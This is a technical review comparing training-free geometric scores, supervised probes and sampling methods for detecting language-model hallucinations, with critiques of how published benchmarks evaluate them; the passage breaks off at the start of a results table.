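# Comparing training-free geometric scores, supervised probes and sampling-based uncertainty for detecting language-model hallucinations

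## The three kinds of detector and how they are scored

Hallucination detection is the task of telling whether a large language model's answer is a hallucination, which here means an answer that is false, or unsupported by the given source, according to the labels of the benchmark in use. A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or documents with reference answers or human annotations. Language models produce text one token (a word or a piece of one) at a time, and the result can be fluent and confident while stating something false or adding details to a summary that the source document does not contain.

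The methods compared here use only signals from a language model, without checking answers against a database or the web. Training-free geometric scores apply a fixed formula to the model's internal vectors. Supervised probes are small classifiers trained on such vectors, using examples of right and wrong answers. Sampling methods ask the model the same question several times and measure how much the answers disagree.

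*OpenHalDet* (Li, Fang and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark that runs 16 detectors on common data, defines a detector as a function that takes a question and an answer and returns 0 if the answer agrees in meaning with the truth and 1 if it does not. Very few methods return 0 or 1 directly. Most return a score that is higher for more suspicious answers, and someone then has to choose the cut-off above which an answer counts as a hallucination.

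Geometric scores and probes both need hidden states. A standard transformer language model passes every token through a stack of layers, and a token's hidden state at a given layer is the vector, a long list of numbers, that the model holds for it there. Each layer updates this vector by adding an attention term, which draws on the vectors of earlier tokens, and a feedforward term, which is computed from that token alone. Azaria and Mitchell (2023), in *The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying*, used two models with 32 layers and 4,096 numbers per vector, so a text of 50 tokens yields 1,600 vectors. The designer of a detector must choose which layer to use and whether to take the last token, an average over tokens, or every token. A model also produces hidden states when it reads text it didn't write, so a detector can score another model's answers.

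### Geometric scores

Chen, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *INSIDE*, proposed EigenScore, the best-known score of this family. The model answers one question K times (they use K = 10), with some randomness in the choice of tokens so that the answers can differ. From each answer EigenScore takes a single hidden state, that of the last token at the middle layer. The K vectors then go into a K × K covariance matrix C, whose entries record how closely each pair of answers lines up. The score is the logarithm of that matrix's determinant, divided by K:

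EigenScore = (1/K) · ln det(C + αI) = (1/K) · (ln λ₁ + ln λ₂ + … + ln λ_K)

The λ's are the eigenvalues of C + αI, where I is the identity matrix and α = 0.001 keeps the determinant from being zero. They measure how far the answers spread along K perpendicular directions.

Suppose all ten answers have the same vector. One eigenvalue is then large and the other nine are zero, apart from the 0.001 that α adds, so each of the nine contributes ln 0.001, or about −6.9, and the score is very low. If the answers differ in meaning, the vectors point in different directions, more of the eigenvalues are sizeable, and the score goes up. A toy case with two answers makes the arithmetic visible. Eigenvalues of 1 and 0.1 have natural logarithms of 0 and −2.30, with a mean of about −1.15. Eigenvalues of 0.1 and 0.01 have logarithms of −2.30 and −4.61, with a mean of about −3.45. The pair with the wider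 spread gets the higher score, and the higher score means more suspicion. (Both numbers are negative, which has no significance of its own.)

Chen and colleagues justify the formula through information theory. For a multivariate Gaussian distribution, the differential entropy, a continuous version of entropy, equals half the log-determinant of the covariance matrix plus a constant. So if the hidden states follow a Gaussian, EigenScore estimates their entropy. With ten points in thousands of dimensions, nobody can really check that assumption, so it is best to treat the argument as motivation. For models that repeat the same wrong answer every time, they also clip unusually large or small activations in the hope that the sampled answers will vary more. The clipped activations are those in the outermost 0.2% on each side of a running store of 3,000 token vectors.

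EigenScore needs no training, but it requires sampling several answers to the same prompt. Papers often list it under "training-free" or "internal-state" methods, alongside scores computed from a single pass over one answer, so readers can't tell from the label that it needs more than one answer.

Sriramanan, Bharti and colleagues, in *LLM-Check*, drop the sampling. Their hidden score also uses a log-determinant, of a different matrix. They join the prompt and one answer into a single text of m tokens, run it through a model once, and set the m hidden states at one layer side by side as the columns of a matrix H. Then

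Hidden score = (1/m) · ln det(HᵀH) = (2/m) · (ln σ₁ + ln σ₂ + … + ln σₘ)

where the σ's are the singular values of H, the square roots of the eigenvalues of HᵀH. Dividing by m removes the explicit dependence on length. Unlike Chen and colleagues, they do not centre the vectors first. Since the method needs only a finished text and one forward pass, it can also run on a substitute: if the model that wrote the answer is closed, an open model reads the answer in its place and supplies the hidden states.

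The same paper also contains an attention score, so it matters which of the two a later comparison quotes. The attention score is the mean log-determinant of each head's attention map, a table of how much weight every token places on itself and on earlier tokens. Because no token can attend to a later one, the table is triangular and its determinant is the product of its diagonal entries, so the score takes very little compute. It is calculated from attention weights, so a good result for it is not evidence about hidden states.

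D-Score, from Raimondi, Evangelista and colleagues (2026), in *D-Score*, starts from the same kind of matrix as the hidden score, with one column per token and one forward pass, and replaces the average by a count. It is the number of singular values that lie within a factor τ of the largest:

D-Score = the number of i for which σ₁/σᵢ ≤ τ, with τ greater than 1

If the singular values are 10, 6, 3 and 0.5 and τ = 4, the ratios are 1, 1.67, 3.33 and 20, so three values pass and the D-Score is 3. The paper's introduction prints the inequality the other way round, but the formal definition and the proofs use the version given here, which is the only one that fits the explanation. Doubling every hidden state doesn't change the D-Score, because it depends only on ratios, but it raises the hidden score by 2 ln 2. The hidden score also gives weight to the smallest singular values, because the logarithm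 of a number near zero is strongly negative, while D-Score leaves them out of its count.

Raimondi and colleagues suppose that the hidden states of a well-supported text's tokens stay within a few dominant directions, and that a claim in conflict with information inside the model adds further directions. They prove that if the conflict adds q directions perpendicular to the existing ones, each no stronger than the strongest existing one and at least 1/τ as strong as it, the D-Score rises by at least q. The proof is sound, but it assumes that real hallucinations add such directions, which is what most needs to be shown. Raimondi and colleagues acknowledge that a false claim that conflicts with nothing inside the model should go undetected, and that a long or varied text may raise the score without containing an error, since the D-Score can be as large as the number of tokens. The method also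 needs data for choosing its three settings, the layer, τ and the cut-off.

EigenScore and the single-pass scores therefore share some linear algebra but rely on different assumptions. EigenScore compares several answers to the same question, which relies on a model's errors varying from sample to sample. The hidden score and D-Score compare tokens within one text, on the assumption that an error changes the text's internal spread. Either assumption could hold without the other. A single-pass score applies to one particular answer, whereas EigenScore gives one number for a question and its whole set of answers, which Sriramanan and colleagues call detection at the population level. EigenScore therefore cannot distinguish right answers from wrong ones within the set.

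### Supervised probes

A supervised probe is a small classifier trained on hidden states, each labeled by whether the corresponding statement or answer was correct. Given a new hidden state, it estimates the probability that the corresponding statement or answer is correct.

Azaria and Mitchell built an early and much-copied supervised probe, SAPLMA (Statement Accuracy Prediction, based on Language Model Activations). They trained it on 6,084 short statements about six topics, including cities, animals and chemical elements. For most topics, they took a table of facts, wrote a true sentence from one row ("The atomic number of Hydrogen is 1") and made a false one by substituting the value from another row (34 in place of 1). They fed each statement to a language model, recorded the activations of one layer, and trained a feedforward network on them. The network has three hidden layers of 256,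 128 and 64 units and a final sigmoid, which maps any number to the range from 0 to 1. The output is the probability that the statement is true, so one minus the output serves as a hallucination score. Because they could not tell in advance which layer would work best, they trained separate classifiers for five layers. For each topic, they trained on the other five and tested on the one left out, which makes it harder for the classifier to succeed by memorising facts about the test topic.

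The simpler and now very common probe is logistic regression on one hidden state h:

P(wrong) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(w·h + b)))

The weights w and the constant b come from the labelled examples. The probe finds the direction in the space of hidden states that best separates right answers from wrong ones, and measures how far a new answer lies along it. *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues, 2024) uses such a probe as its supervised comparison. That probe takes the final hidden state and predicts whether the model answered the question correctly. Its training labels describe the model's own answers, whereas SAPLMA's describe sentences that its designers supplied.

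A probe is trained to predict labels rather than to detect truth as such, so it will use anything in the hidden state that correlates with those labels. This may include the topic, the length of the answer or how common the words are.

### Disagreement among sampled answers

Sampling methods rely on the observation that a model without a firm basis for an answer tends to give different answers on different tries. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of a model asked for the target of the drug sotorasib. It sometimes answers KRASG12C, which is right, and sometimes KRASG12D, which is wrong, when only the random seed changes. They call such errors confabulations, meaning claims that are both wrong and arbitrary.

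Semantic entropy first groups answers by meaning instead of counting different strings, because "Paris", "It's Paris" and "The capital of France is Paris" are the same answer. Farquhar and colleagues sample ten answers and use a second language model to judge whether one answer entails another, meaning that if the first is true, the second must be too. Two answers belong in the same group only if each entails the other. For example, "in the north of Paris" entails "in Paris", but "in Paris" does not entail "in the north of Paris", so they belong in different groups. The test takes the question into account because "Paris" on its own is not a complete claim. Each new answer joins an existing group if it matches that group's first member, and otherwise starts a new group.

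The score is then the entropy of the groups:

Semantic entropy = −(p₁ ln p₁ + p₂ ln p₂ + …)

where p₁ is the probability of the first group, p₂ that of the second, and so on. In the full version, each p comes from the probabilities that the model assigned to the tokens of its answers, adjusted for length. The discrete version simply uses the share of answers in each group, and thus works with nothing but text. Suppose five answers fall into groups of 3, 1 and 1. The shares are 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2, and the terms are 0.31, 0.32 and 0.32, which add up to about 0.95 nats (a nat is the unit of entropy under natural logarithms). Five answers with the same meaning give 0. Five with five different meanings give ln 5, or about 1.61, the highest value possible with five samples.

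The entailment step can wrongly separate compatible answers. In one of Farquhar and colleagues' examples, some answers gave the launch of a television service as 1998 and others as 1 October 1998. The procedure put the two forms into separate groups and reported uncertainty, although both were equally good answers to that question. Semantic entropy can also be too low. If the model has learnt a misconception from its training data and gives the same wrong answer ten times, the entropy is zero. Farquhar and colleagues don't intend their method to detect such consistent errors. Benchmarks generally still count them as hallucinations, and every method that depends on disagreement between answers will miss them. This includes EigenScore, although feature clipping is an attempt to reduce the problem.

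SelfCheckGPT is an older sampling method that compares one main answer with the sampled ones. In Li and colleagues' implementation of its entailment variant, one of several variants, an entailment model estimates the probability that each sampled answer contradicts each sentence of the main answer. The method averages these probabilities over the samples for each sentence and uses the highest average as the score for the whole answer. It needs only text, and because it scores the main answer against the samples, two answers to the same question can receive different scores. Lexical similarity, a cruder related method, measures the average word overlap between all pairs of sampled answers.

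Perplexity is a baseline so cheap that any comparison ought to include it. It uses neither hidden states nor repeated answers, only the probability the model gave to each token of the answer it wrote:

Perplexity = exp(−(1/T) · (ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_T))

Here T is the number of tokens and each p is the probability of one token given everything before it. Three tokens with probabilities 0.9, 0.5 and 0.8 give a perplexity of about 1.41, and a perfectly predictable answer gives 1. Some papers leave out the exponential, which changes the scores but not their ranking. Perplexity's main weakness is that it doesn't distinguish between a token that is improbable because the fact is doubtful and one that is improbable because the sentence could be phrased in several good ways.

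### Methods that borrow from two families

Semantic entropy probes are meant to keep the signal of sampling without sampling several answers to every question. Kossen, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Semantic Entropy Probes*, sample ten answers to each of a set of questions and compute the semantic entropy of those answers. They split the entropies into "high" and "low" at the threshold that minimizes squared variation within the two groups, then train a logistic regression to predict the label from one hidden state of a single answer. At test time the probe needs only one hidden state, which can even come from the last token of the question, before the model has written anything.

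Training requires no correctness labels, so any suitable set of questions will do. The method still fits a classifier, however, so it is not training-free. The classifier is trained to predict uncertainty, so when the model confidently repeats an error and semantic entropy is low, the probe learns to output "low" as well. Kossen and colleagues compare it with what they call accuracy probes, which use the same logistic regression but are trained on labels of right and wrong.

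*HaloScope* (Du, Xiao and Li, 2024) combines a geometric score with a classifier. It starts with a large set of a model's answers to many different questions, with no labels showing which are true. It takes one hidden state per answer, subtracts the average, and uses a singular value decomposition to find the few directions along which these states vary most. An answer's provisional score is the size of its squared projection onto those directions, weighted by the singular values. The method provisionally labels answers above a cut-off as hallucinated and the rest as true, then trains a small neural network on these labels. The idea is that hallucinations are a minority and lie further from the centre. It is hard to see why they would still lie further out if most of the answers were false.

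Du and colleagues do not train on correctness labels, but they still need a small validation set of 100 question-answer pairs to choose the layer, the number of directions and the cut-off.

*OpenHalDet* tests adapted versions of SEP (semantic entropy probes) and HaloScope that use labels, unlike the originals. Li and colleagues' SEP is a logistic regression fit to labels of correct and hallucinated answers, which makes it an ordinary supervised probe. Their HaloScope uses the training labels to choose how many directions to keep, whether high or low scores indicate hallucination, and the classification threshold. Their results for the two methods therefore don't show how the label-free originals would have performed.

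### AUROC

These scores are on different scales. A probe returns a probability, D-Score a whole number, and EigenScore something like −3.45. To compare them, most papers report AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. The curve plots the hit rate against the false-alarm rate at every possible cut-off, and the area under it is the chance that a random hallucinated answer gets a higher score than a random correct one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.0. Many papers multiply AUROC by 100.

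Suppose a detector gives two hallucinated answers scores of 0.9 and 0.6, and three correct answers scores of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1. There are six ways to pair a hallucinated answer with a correct one. The hallucinated answer scores higher in every pair except 0.6 and 0.7, so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83. A tied pair would count as half, which matters for a score like D-Score that takes only whole values.

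AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, which makes it convenient but means that it neither sets a threshold nor measures calibration. With the five answers above, a cut-off of 0.5 catches both hallucinations but raises one false alarm, while a cut-off of 0.8 catches one hallucination and raises none. The AUROC is 0.83 in either case, so whoever runs the detector still has to choose a cut-off. Calibration is whether the scores match error rates, so that answers scored 0.9 are wrong nine times in ten. Halving every score in the example leaves the AUROC unchanged, but anyone who read the halved scores as probabilities of error would trust all five answers.

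AUROC does not depend on the share of answers that are hallucinated, so it does not show how often a detector's flags are right. For example, a detector might flag 80% of hallucinated answers and 10% of correct ones. If half of all answers are hallucinated, about 89% of its flags are right. If only 5% are hallucinated, about 30% of its flags are right, even though its AUROC is the same.

Some papers also report a measure closer to practical use. Sriramanan and colleagues report the share of hallucinations caught at a 5% false-alarm rate. Farquhar and colleagues use the area under the rejection accuracy curve (AURAC). They have the system decline the questions whose scores most strongly suggest hallucination, measure accuracy on the rest, and summarise the result over all rejection rates. AURAC shows how much a user would gain from refusals, but it also depends on the model's overall accuracy,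 so it is a poor way to compare results from papers that test different models.

### What each method needs

Li and colleagues tabulate the access, sampling and training that their 16 detectors require. The table here does the same for the original versions of the methods defined above. "Correctness labels" means only labels used to compute the score or fit the classifier. All the methods also need some labelled answers to choose a final cut-off by its error rates, and training-free scores need them to pick the best layer.

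| Method | Correctness labels | Extra generations | Access to the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | No | No | Token probabilities |
| SelfCheckGPT | No | Yes, for every question | Text only |
| Semantic entropy | No | Yes, for every question | Token probabilities; text only in the discrete version |
| EigenScore | No | Yes, for every question | Hidden states |
| Hidden score (LLM-Check) | No | No | Hidden states, of the model itself or a substitute |
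| D-Score | No, but layer, τ and cut-off need validation data | No | Hidden states |
| SAPLMA and logistic-regression probes | Yes | No | Hidden states |
| Semantic entropy probe | No | Only to build the training set | Hidden states |
| HaloScope | Not for training; 100 validation pairs for its settings | No | Hidden states |

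## How to set up a fair comparison, and what distorts one

Detectors need different things to work, so a test can easily deprive one method of what it needs or give another something it would never have in real use. Published comparisons have done both. The choices that matter most are who writes the answers, who labels them, how the data are split, how each method is built, and how many answers the final score is based on.

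### Who writes the answer

In a supplied-answer protocol, the benchmark provides the right and wrong answers and the model only reads them. In an own-answer protocol, the model writes the answer and a judge, usually another language model, labels it. Supplied answers need no new labelling and can be split evenly between right and wrong. But most people who want a detector want it to check what their model has just written.

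*Hallucination Is Linearly Decodable from Mid-Layer Hidden States in Quantized LLMs* (Aiersilan, 2026) used supplied answers to compare probes with sampling methods. It tested three open models with 7 to 8 billion parameters (Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B and Qwen2.5-7B) on four datasets of 400 items each: TruthfulQA, whose wrong answers imitate common human errors; HaluEval-QA, which adds a supporting passage to each question; FEVER, a set of claims that Wikipedia supports or refutes; and a custom set of simple facts. For the probes, the model received each question with one candidate answer, and a linear classifier classified the hidden state of the last token. For the sampling methods, the model received only the question and generated ten new answers for EigenScore and five for self-consistency, which measures how well the sampled answers agree.

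The linear probes scored between 0.904 and 1.000. EigenScore stayed between 0.433 and 0.529, and no version of self-consistency got above 0.541.

The sampling methods could not have won this comparison, because their samples come from the question alone and contain no information about which candidate answer the benchmark has attached to it. Suppose that one question has an EigenScore of −1 and another has −3, and that each appears once with a right answer and once with a wrong one. The wrong answers then have scores of −1 and −3, and so do the right answers. There are four ways to pair a wrong answer with a right one. The wrong answer scores higher in one pair, lower in another and the same in the other two, so the AUROC is exactly 0.5. Drawing new samples for each copy of the question adds noise but no information. Any score computed from the question alone will end up at 0.5 on such data,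 even if it is good at predicting which questions the model will get wrong.

Aiersilan acknowledges this mismatch, notes that the two families measure different things, and expects sampling methods to perform better when models write their own answers. The mismatch does not affect single-pass geometric scores such as LLM-Check's hidden score or D-Score, because they are computed from the supplied answer, as a probe's score is. The study did not test these scores, so its EigenScore result is not evidence for or against them.

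The probes' high scores also need some discounting. The model's own false answers were probable enough for it to generate, so they may be much harder to detect than false answers written by someone else, to which the model may assign a low probability.

### Wording that gives the answer away

Supplied answers cause another problem when right and wrong answers differ in style. *HaluEval* (2023) contains 30,000 hallucinated samples for question answering, dialogue and summarization, generated by an automatic two-step process. If the generated answers tend to be longer or more elaborate than the right ones, a probe can score well by learning that difference instead of detecting false content.

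In one of Aiersilan's side results, attention entropy in the first layer scored between 0.866 and 0.941 on HaluEval-QA. Attention entropy measures how widely the last token spreads its attention over the text. Aiersilan attributes the result to attention concentrating on the relevant part of the passage when the passage supports the answer. That could be right, but the first layer has done very little processing, and the maximum possible entropy rises with the number of tokens, so answer length seems at least as good an explanation.

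Hussain and Kantarcioglu (2026), in *PARALLAX*, set out to measure such shortcuts. They ran 22 detection methods on six collections of labelled answers, using Llama-3.3-70B as the main model. They also tested eleven other models, from 3.8 to 72 billion parameters, with a few methods on two of the collections. They call four of the collections (HaluEval, TruthfulQA, the medical set MedHallu and a legal set) "teacher-forced", meaning that the prompt already contains answer text. They call the other two, RAGTruth and HaluBench, "live-generated", meaning that the model responds freely.

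Hussain and Kantarcioglu's control, TXTEMB, uses only the text, not a model's internal states. It represents each text by its words, with more weight on words that are rare in the collection, and computes the cosine similarity between the hallucinated answer and the reference answer. Its AUROC is 0.98 on HaluEval, 0.89 on the legal set, 0.71 on MedHallu and 0.69 on TruthfulQA. If a detector's AUROC is within 0.05 of the control's, they flag the result as an artifact of how the benchmark was made.

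The control uses the reference answer, which no real detector has. If the right answers are near copies of the reference, similarity to the reference will separate right from wrong almost perfectly, even when nothing in an answer's own wording shows whether it is right. A fairer control would be a classifier trained only on the text of the answers, with features such as word counts and length. The flagging rule is also rough, since two methods can both score 0.98 for different reasons.

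DRIFT, Hussain and Kantarcioglu's supervised probe, averages the hidden states of the answer's tokens at each of four layers, between 60% and 85% of the way through the model. It then feeds the differences between every pair of these averages to a logistic regression. DRIFT scored 0.96 on HaluEval's supplied answers, but 0.62 when the model wrote its own answers to HaluEval questions.

A fall as large as 0.34 is good evidence that a score on supplied answers is a poor guide to performance on a model's own. But wording may not explain the whole fall, because the re-run changed the answers, their labels and the difficulty of the errors all at once. Hussain and Kantarcioglu also don't explain how they labelled the new answers, and their tables give DRIFT two different scores on MedHallu, 0.55 in the main results and 0.89 in the table meant to verify them.

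### Were the "live" answers really live?

PARALLAX's main conclusion is that most label-free detectors perform close to chance once the shortcuts are removed. This depends on the models having written the RAGTruth and HaluBench answers themselves, which they probably didn't.

*How to Choose a Threshold for an Evaluation Metric* (2024) describes each HaluBench entry as a passage, a question, an answer and a PASS or FAIL label. The label applies only to that answer, so a different answer from a tested model would need a new label. Hussain and Kantarcioglu give HaluBench's own labels as their source and report a single balance of exactly 250 to 250, which a dozen models writing their own answers would be unlikely to produce. HaluBench also appeared in 2024, so its labels cannot describe answers from Qwen3, a 2025 model family with two members in the study. These details suggest that the study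 scored the answers supplied with HaluBench, not new ones from the tested models. The same may be true of RAGTruth, also from 2024, which comes with expert annotations of existing answers.

The tested models therefore most likely read answers that other models had written. That is still the supplied-answer protocol, although the prompt did not contain both answers. EigenScore's 0.50 and SelfCheckGPT's 0.54 on HaluBench would be affected by the same mismatch as in Aiersilan's study, because the samples came from one model and the answer under test from another.

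EigenScore's result may have an even simpler explanation. According to the paper's appendix, all generation ran at temperature 0, where a model always picks its most probable next token. Ten samples would then be identical, with no spread to measure. The methods section describes ten random samples, so one description must be wrong. But EigenScore scored exactly 0.50 on four of the six collections, which is what identical samples would tend to produce.

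The second weak point is the text control, TXTEMB. A figure in the paper shows it scoring about 0.50 on the two "live" collections, which is the main argument for calling them clean, but the results table gives 0.77 on HaluBench and no value for RAGTruth. By the paper's own measure, HaluBench is therefore more open to text shortcuts than MedHallu or TruthfulQA, both of which the paper classes as contaminated. DRIFT scores 0.915 on HaluBench, 0.144 above the control, so the probe may well detect something TXTEMB misses, but a weak text control can't rule out cues such as length.

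The claims about RAGTruth also need checking against the table. In the text, every method scores between 0.43 and 0.57 on RAGTruth, but in the table one scores 0.39 and another, based on variance across samples, scores 0.78.

PARALLAX is useful mainly as a warning about HaluEval's supplied answers, but it is poor evidence of how well sampling methods detect hallucinations in a model's own answers.

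### Who decides what counts as wrong

Own-answer tests avoid these problems but need new labels for every model. An easy way to produce the labels is to compare the wording of each answer with a reference. ROUGE-L, a common choice, finds the longest sequence of words that the two texts share in the same order, then combines precision (the sequence's share of the answer) with recall (the sequence's share of the reference). Many papers count an answer as correct if this score is above 0.3.

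The rule gives low scores to correct answers written as full sentences. If the reference is "Paris" and the model writes "The capital of France is Paris", the precision is 1/6 and the recall is 1, so the combined score is 2/7, or about 0.29. The rule then labels the answer a hallucination because of its length, which makes any detector whose score rises with length look better than it is.

Janiak, Binkowski and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Progress*, measured how labels distort a comparison on three question-answering datasets with Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B. They tested the same detectors on the same answers, labelled once with ROUGE-L and once with GPT-4o-mini as judge. The change of labels reversed the ranking of two well-known methods. Averaged over the datasets, EigenScore beat semantic entropy under the ROUGE-L labels, by 0.763 to 0.751 on Llama and 0.817 to 0.782 on Mistral.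 Under the judge's labels it lost, by 0.686 to 0.760 on Llama and 0.656 to 0.712 on Mistral.

They also report that simple statistics of answer length match or beat semantic entropy, so length belongs among the baselines along with perplexity. When they showed the models five example answers first, the gap between EigenScore's two scores on Llama shrank from 0.077 to 0.014, probably because the models then gave short answers like the references.

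Three people labelled 200 of Mistral's answers to check the judge, which agreed with them far better than ROUGE-L did (0.72 against 0.14 on the paper's agreement measure). But Janiak and colleagues deliberately included many answers on which the two automatic labels conflicted, so these figures don't estimate error rates on ordinary answers. Their percentages also make the drops in score look larger. For perplexity, they report a 45.9% drop because they divide the fall from 0.852 to 0.584 by the lower figure, but the drop is 31% of the starting value.

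How refusals are scored can also shift a ranking. Janiak and colleagues count "I don't know" as a hallucination, whereas Li and colleagues drop such answers from *OpenHalDet*. If a model refuses in all ten samples, its semantic entropy is zero, which counts as a missed hallucination under the first rule and is ignored under the second. Both rules are defensible, but their results are not comparable.

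### Splits and settings

A supervised probe needs separate answers for training and testing. If a benchmark supplies several answers to each question, all of them should go in the same split, because otherwise the probe may be tested on questions it saw in training. Aiersilan balances the classes across the splits but does not mention keeping each question's answers together.

The home-made set of facts has a more obvious problem, which is that some facts must occur several times. It draws on 30 countries, 20 chemical elements, 20 books and 8 planets, for a total of 78 facts. With one true and one false item per fact, that gives 156 items, but the study reports 400. A random split will therefore put the same fact, and perhaps the same sentence, into both training and test data. The perfect scores of 1.000 come from this set, so readers would be wise to ignore them.

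Test information can also leak through the choice of settings. Aiersilan trains a probe at every layer and reports the layer with the highest average score, but tests EigenScore only at the final layer, although its designers used the middle one. Picking the best layer probably inflates the probes' scores only slightly, since Aiersilan estimates that fixing the layer would lower them by at most 0.02. Researchers should choose every method's settings on the same validation answers, and nobody should look at the test answers until the settings are final. This applies to training-free scores as well, because somebody has to choose a layer for them.

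Even with a clean train-test split, the test data resemble the probe's training data, so measuring its performance on an unfamiliar dataset requires a separate test.

### One name, several implementations

*OpenHalDet* is the most careful attempt so far to keep everything but the detector the same. Li and colleagues run 16 detectors on 17 datasets, which cover question answering, document-based answers, summaries, mathematics, science, code, tool use and multilingual reading. They use four Llama and Qwen models on all the datasets and a 70-billion-parameter Llama on some of them. Each model writes one main answer and five random samples per input, and GPT-4o-mini labels the main answer with access to the references. Every detector works from the same stored answers, token probabilities and hidden states. Li and colleagues split each dataset 60/20/20 into training, validation and test data,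 keeping the proportion of hallucinations the same in each part.

Differences between detectors' scores in this benchmark therefore never come from one detector getting easier answers. The models also write their own answers on HaluEval-QA and RAGTruth, so the "RAGTruth" scores in *OpenHalDet* and PARALLAX come from different tests.

The detectors are less faithful to their originals. For EigenScore, Li and colleagues use five samples instead of ten, average over the answer's tokens instead of taking the last one, and read the last layer instead of the middle one. This version may be weaker than the one its designers proposed, but measuring the difference would require running both.

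*OpenHalDet* may have put semantic entropy at a greater disadvantage. Its version weights samples by the likelihood of the whole sequence, and its description does not mention the original's adjustment for length. For example, two 40-token answers with different meanings might have log-likelihoods of −20 and −30. Without the adjustment, the first gets more than 99.99% of the weight and the entropy is almost zero. Dividing by length first gives log-likelihoods of −0.5 and −0.75, weights of about 0.56 and 0.44, and an entropy of 0.69, close to the maximum for two answers. If the code also omits the adjustment, semantic entropy will fail on long answers because of this implementation rather than the idea behind the method.

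Other changes favour the renamed method. The original MIND, a classifier on hidden states, was trained on automatically generated labels. The benchmark's version is trained on hallucination labels, as is its "SEP". The appendix describes this training, but the overview table still lists MIND as unsupervised and SEP as learning from semantic entropy. The table can therefore mislead readers into taking MIND's good results as a success for label-free detection, when they come from a supervised probe.

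The name SAPLMA also covers several detectors. The original is a network with three hidden layers, *OpenHalDet* uses two, and PARALLAX uses a logistic regression. On HaluEval's supplied answers, PARALLAX reports 0.54 for SAPLMA, whereas Aiersilan's SAPLMA-style linear probes score at least 0.997 on HaluEval-QA. The models and prompt layouts differ, but such a large gap between two trained probes suggests an error somewhere. The 0.54 is also hard to reconcile with PARALLAX's own argument, since a trained probe should have found a shortcut that scores 0.98.

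### Which way a score points

A detector is only usable if its user knows in advance whether a high score indicates a hallucination, and this is not always obvious. In PARALLAX, a classifier based on the variance of hidden states across samples scored 0.27 on TruthfulQA, far worse than guessing. Hussain and Kantarcioglu explain that the false answers there are popular myths, which the model repeats with little variation. Reversing the classifier's scores would raise the result to 0.73, but they rightly report 0.27 and mention 0.73 in a note.

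Li and colleagues instead use the test labels to decide, for each dataset, whether high or low values of a score indicate hallucination, and their per-dataset tables contain no AUROC below 0.5. In effect, an AUROC of 0.27 becomes 0.73. This gives training-free scores a little hidden supervision. Supervised probes gain less because they have normally learned the direction from their training labels.

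The flip also makes useless detectors look slightly useful. For a score with no information, the standard error of the AUROC is

√((n₁ + n₂ + 1) / (12 · n₁ · n₂))

where n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of hallucinated and correct answers. Reporting whichever of A and 1 − A is larger raises the average result by about 0.8 standard errors. With 200 answers split evenly, the standard error is 0.041 and a worthless detector will average about 0.53. With 33 answers split 23 to 10, the standard error is 0.111 and the average is about 0.59. So a table of values between 0.50 and 0.60 may contain nothing but noise.

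When a probe beats a training-free score in *OpenHalDet*, it does so even though the training-free score gets this help. The paper's weaker versions of EigenScore and perhaps semantic entropy favor the probe instead, and nobody has measured which effect is larger. A fairer comparison would fix the score's direction on validation data, or take it from the method's theory and accept an occasional result as low as 0.27.

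### Sampling error

Li and colleagues provide 95% intervals for ten detectors on seven datasets, all with the 3-billion-parameter Llama. They draw 1,000 random resamples of the test answers and recompute the AUROC each time. These are three of the detectors on three of the datasets:

| Dataset | Test answers | Perplexity | SelfCheckGPT (entailment) | SAPLMA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA (trivia questions) | 1,964 | 0.83 (0.81–0.85) | 0.85 (0.83–0.86) | 0.83 (0.81–0.84) |
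| XSum (one-sentence summaries) | 200 | 0.58 (0.50–0.66) | 0.70 (0.63–0.77) | 0.57 (0.48–0.65) |
| HumanEval (programming tasks) | 33 | 0.53 (0.30–0.77) | 0.53 (0.31–0.76) | 0.78 (0.56–0.94) |

On HumanEval, SAPLMA leads by 0.25, but the intervals still overlap heavily. On XSum, a difference of a few hundredths is meaningless. Only a dataset the size of TriviaQA can begin to distinguish detectors with similar scores. EigenScore and semantic entropy, the two methods most disputed in the literature, have no intervals.

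Two detectors can still differ when their intervals overlap. Because both scored the same answers, a better check is to resample those answers and compute the difference between the two AUROCs each time. If the difference stays above zero in nearly all resamples, the lead is probably real for that set of answers. Resampling the answers doesn't capture variation from other sources, such as generation, labelling and training, which Li and colleagues ran only once, with one random seed.

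PARALLAX also reports intervals, but they are suspiciously narrow. The interval for DRIFT on HaluBench runs from 0.889 to 0.938, which is about the width to expect from all 500 answers. A 20% test set has only 100 answers and should give an interval roughly twice as wide. The interval for SAPLMA on TruthfulQA also has about the width to expect from the whole dataset. Using every answer would be harmless if each score came from a probe that had not trained on that answer, but PARALLAX doesn't say that it did. Its permutation test, which shuffles the labels and checks that the average AUROC is near 0.5, can't settle this, because shuffled labels give about 0.5 for any fixed set of scores, good or bad.

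### A checklist for reading a comparison table

- Who wrote the answers? If it was not the tested model, disregard the results of methods that sample from the question alone.
- Does "geometric" or "internal-state" mean a multi-sample score such as EigenScore, or a single-pass score such as D-Score?
- Does the table include perplexity, answer length and a classifier that sees only the answer's text?
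- Did a judge or a word-overlap rule label the answers, and what happened to refusals?
- Do all answers to one question fall on the same side of the split, and which data decided the layer and other settings?
- Does the appendix describe the method that the table names, with the original layer, number of samples and training labels?
- Is any AUROC below 0.5? If a large table has none, somebody has probably flipped the scores.
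- How many test answers are there, and is the lead larger than the sampling error of the difference?

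## What papers proposing training-free scores reported

Four papers introduced EigenScore, the hidden score, Chain-of-Embedding and D-Score, and each reported that its method beat nearly all the others it tested. Most of those others were probability scores that take little compute or measures of disagreement among samples. Beating them is only weak evidence of how a score compares with supervised probes, because even the best method that uses no labels can do worse than a classifier trained on labels. The four papers contain only three comparisons with classifiers trained on internal states, and each was small or unbalanced.

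### EigenScore and its sampling rivals

Chen and colleagues ran their main tests in 2024 on LLaMA-7B, LLaMA-13B and OPT-6.7B, which are now old models. The models generated their own answers to questions from four datasets. CoQA and SQuAD supply a passage with each question, while Natural Questions and TriviaQA require the model to answer from its training. The results below are for LLaMA-7B and count an answer as correct if its sentence embedding has a cosine similarity above 0.9 with the reference answer's. Length-normalised entropy is the negative log-probability per token, averaged over the samples.

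| Dataset | Questions | Perplexity | Length-normalised entropy | Lexical similarity | EigenScore |
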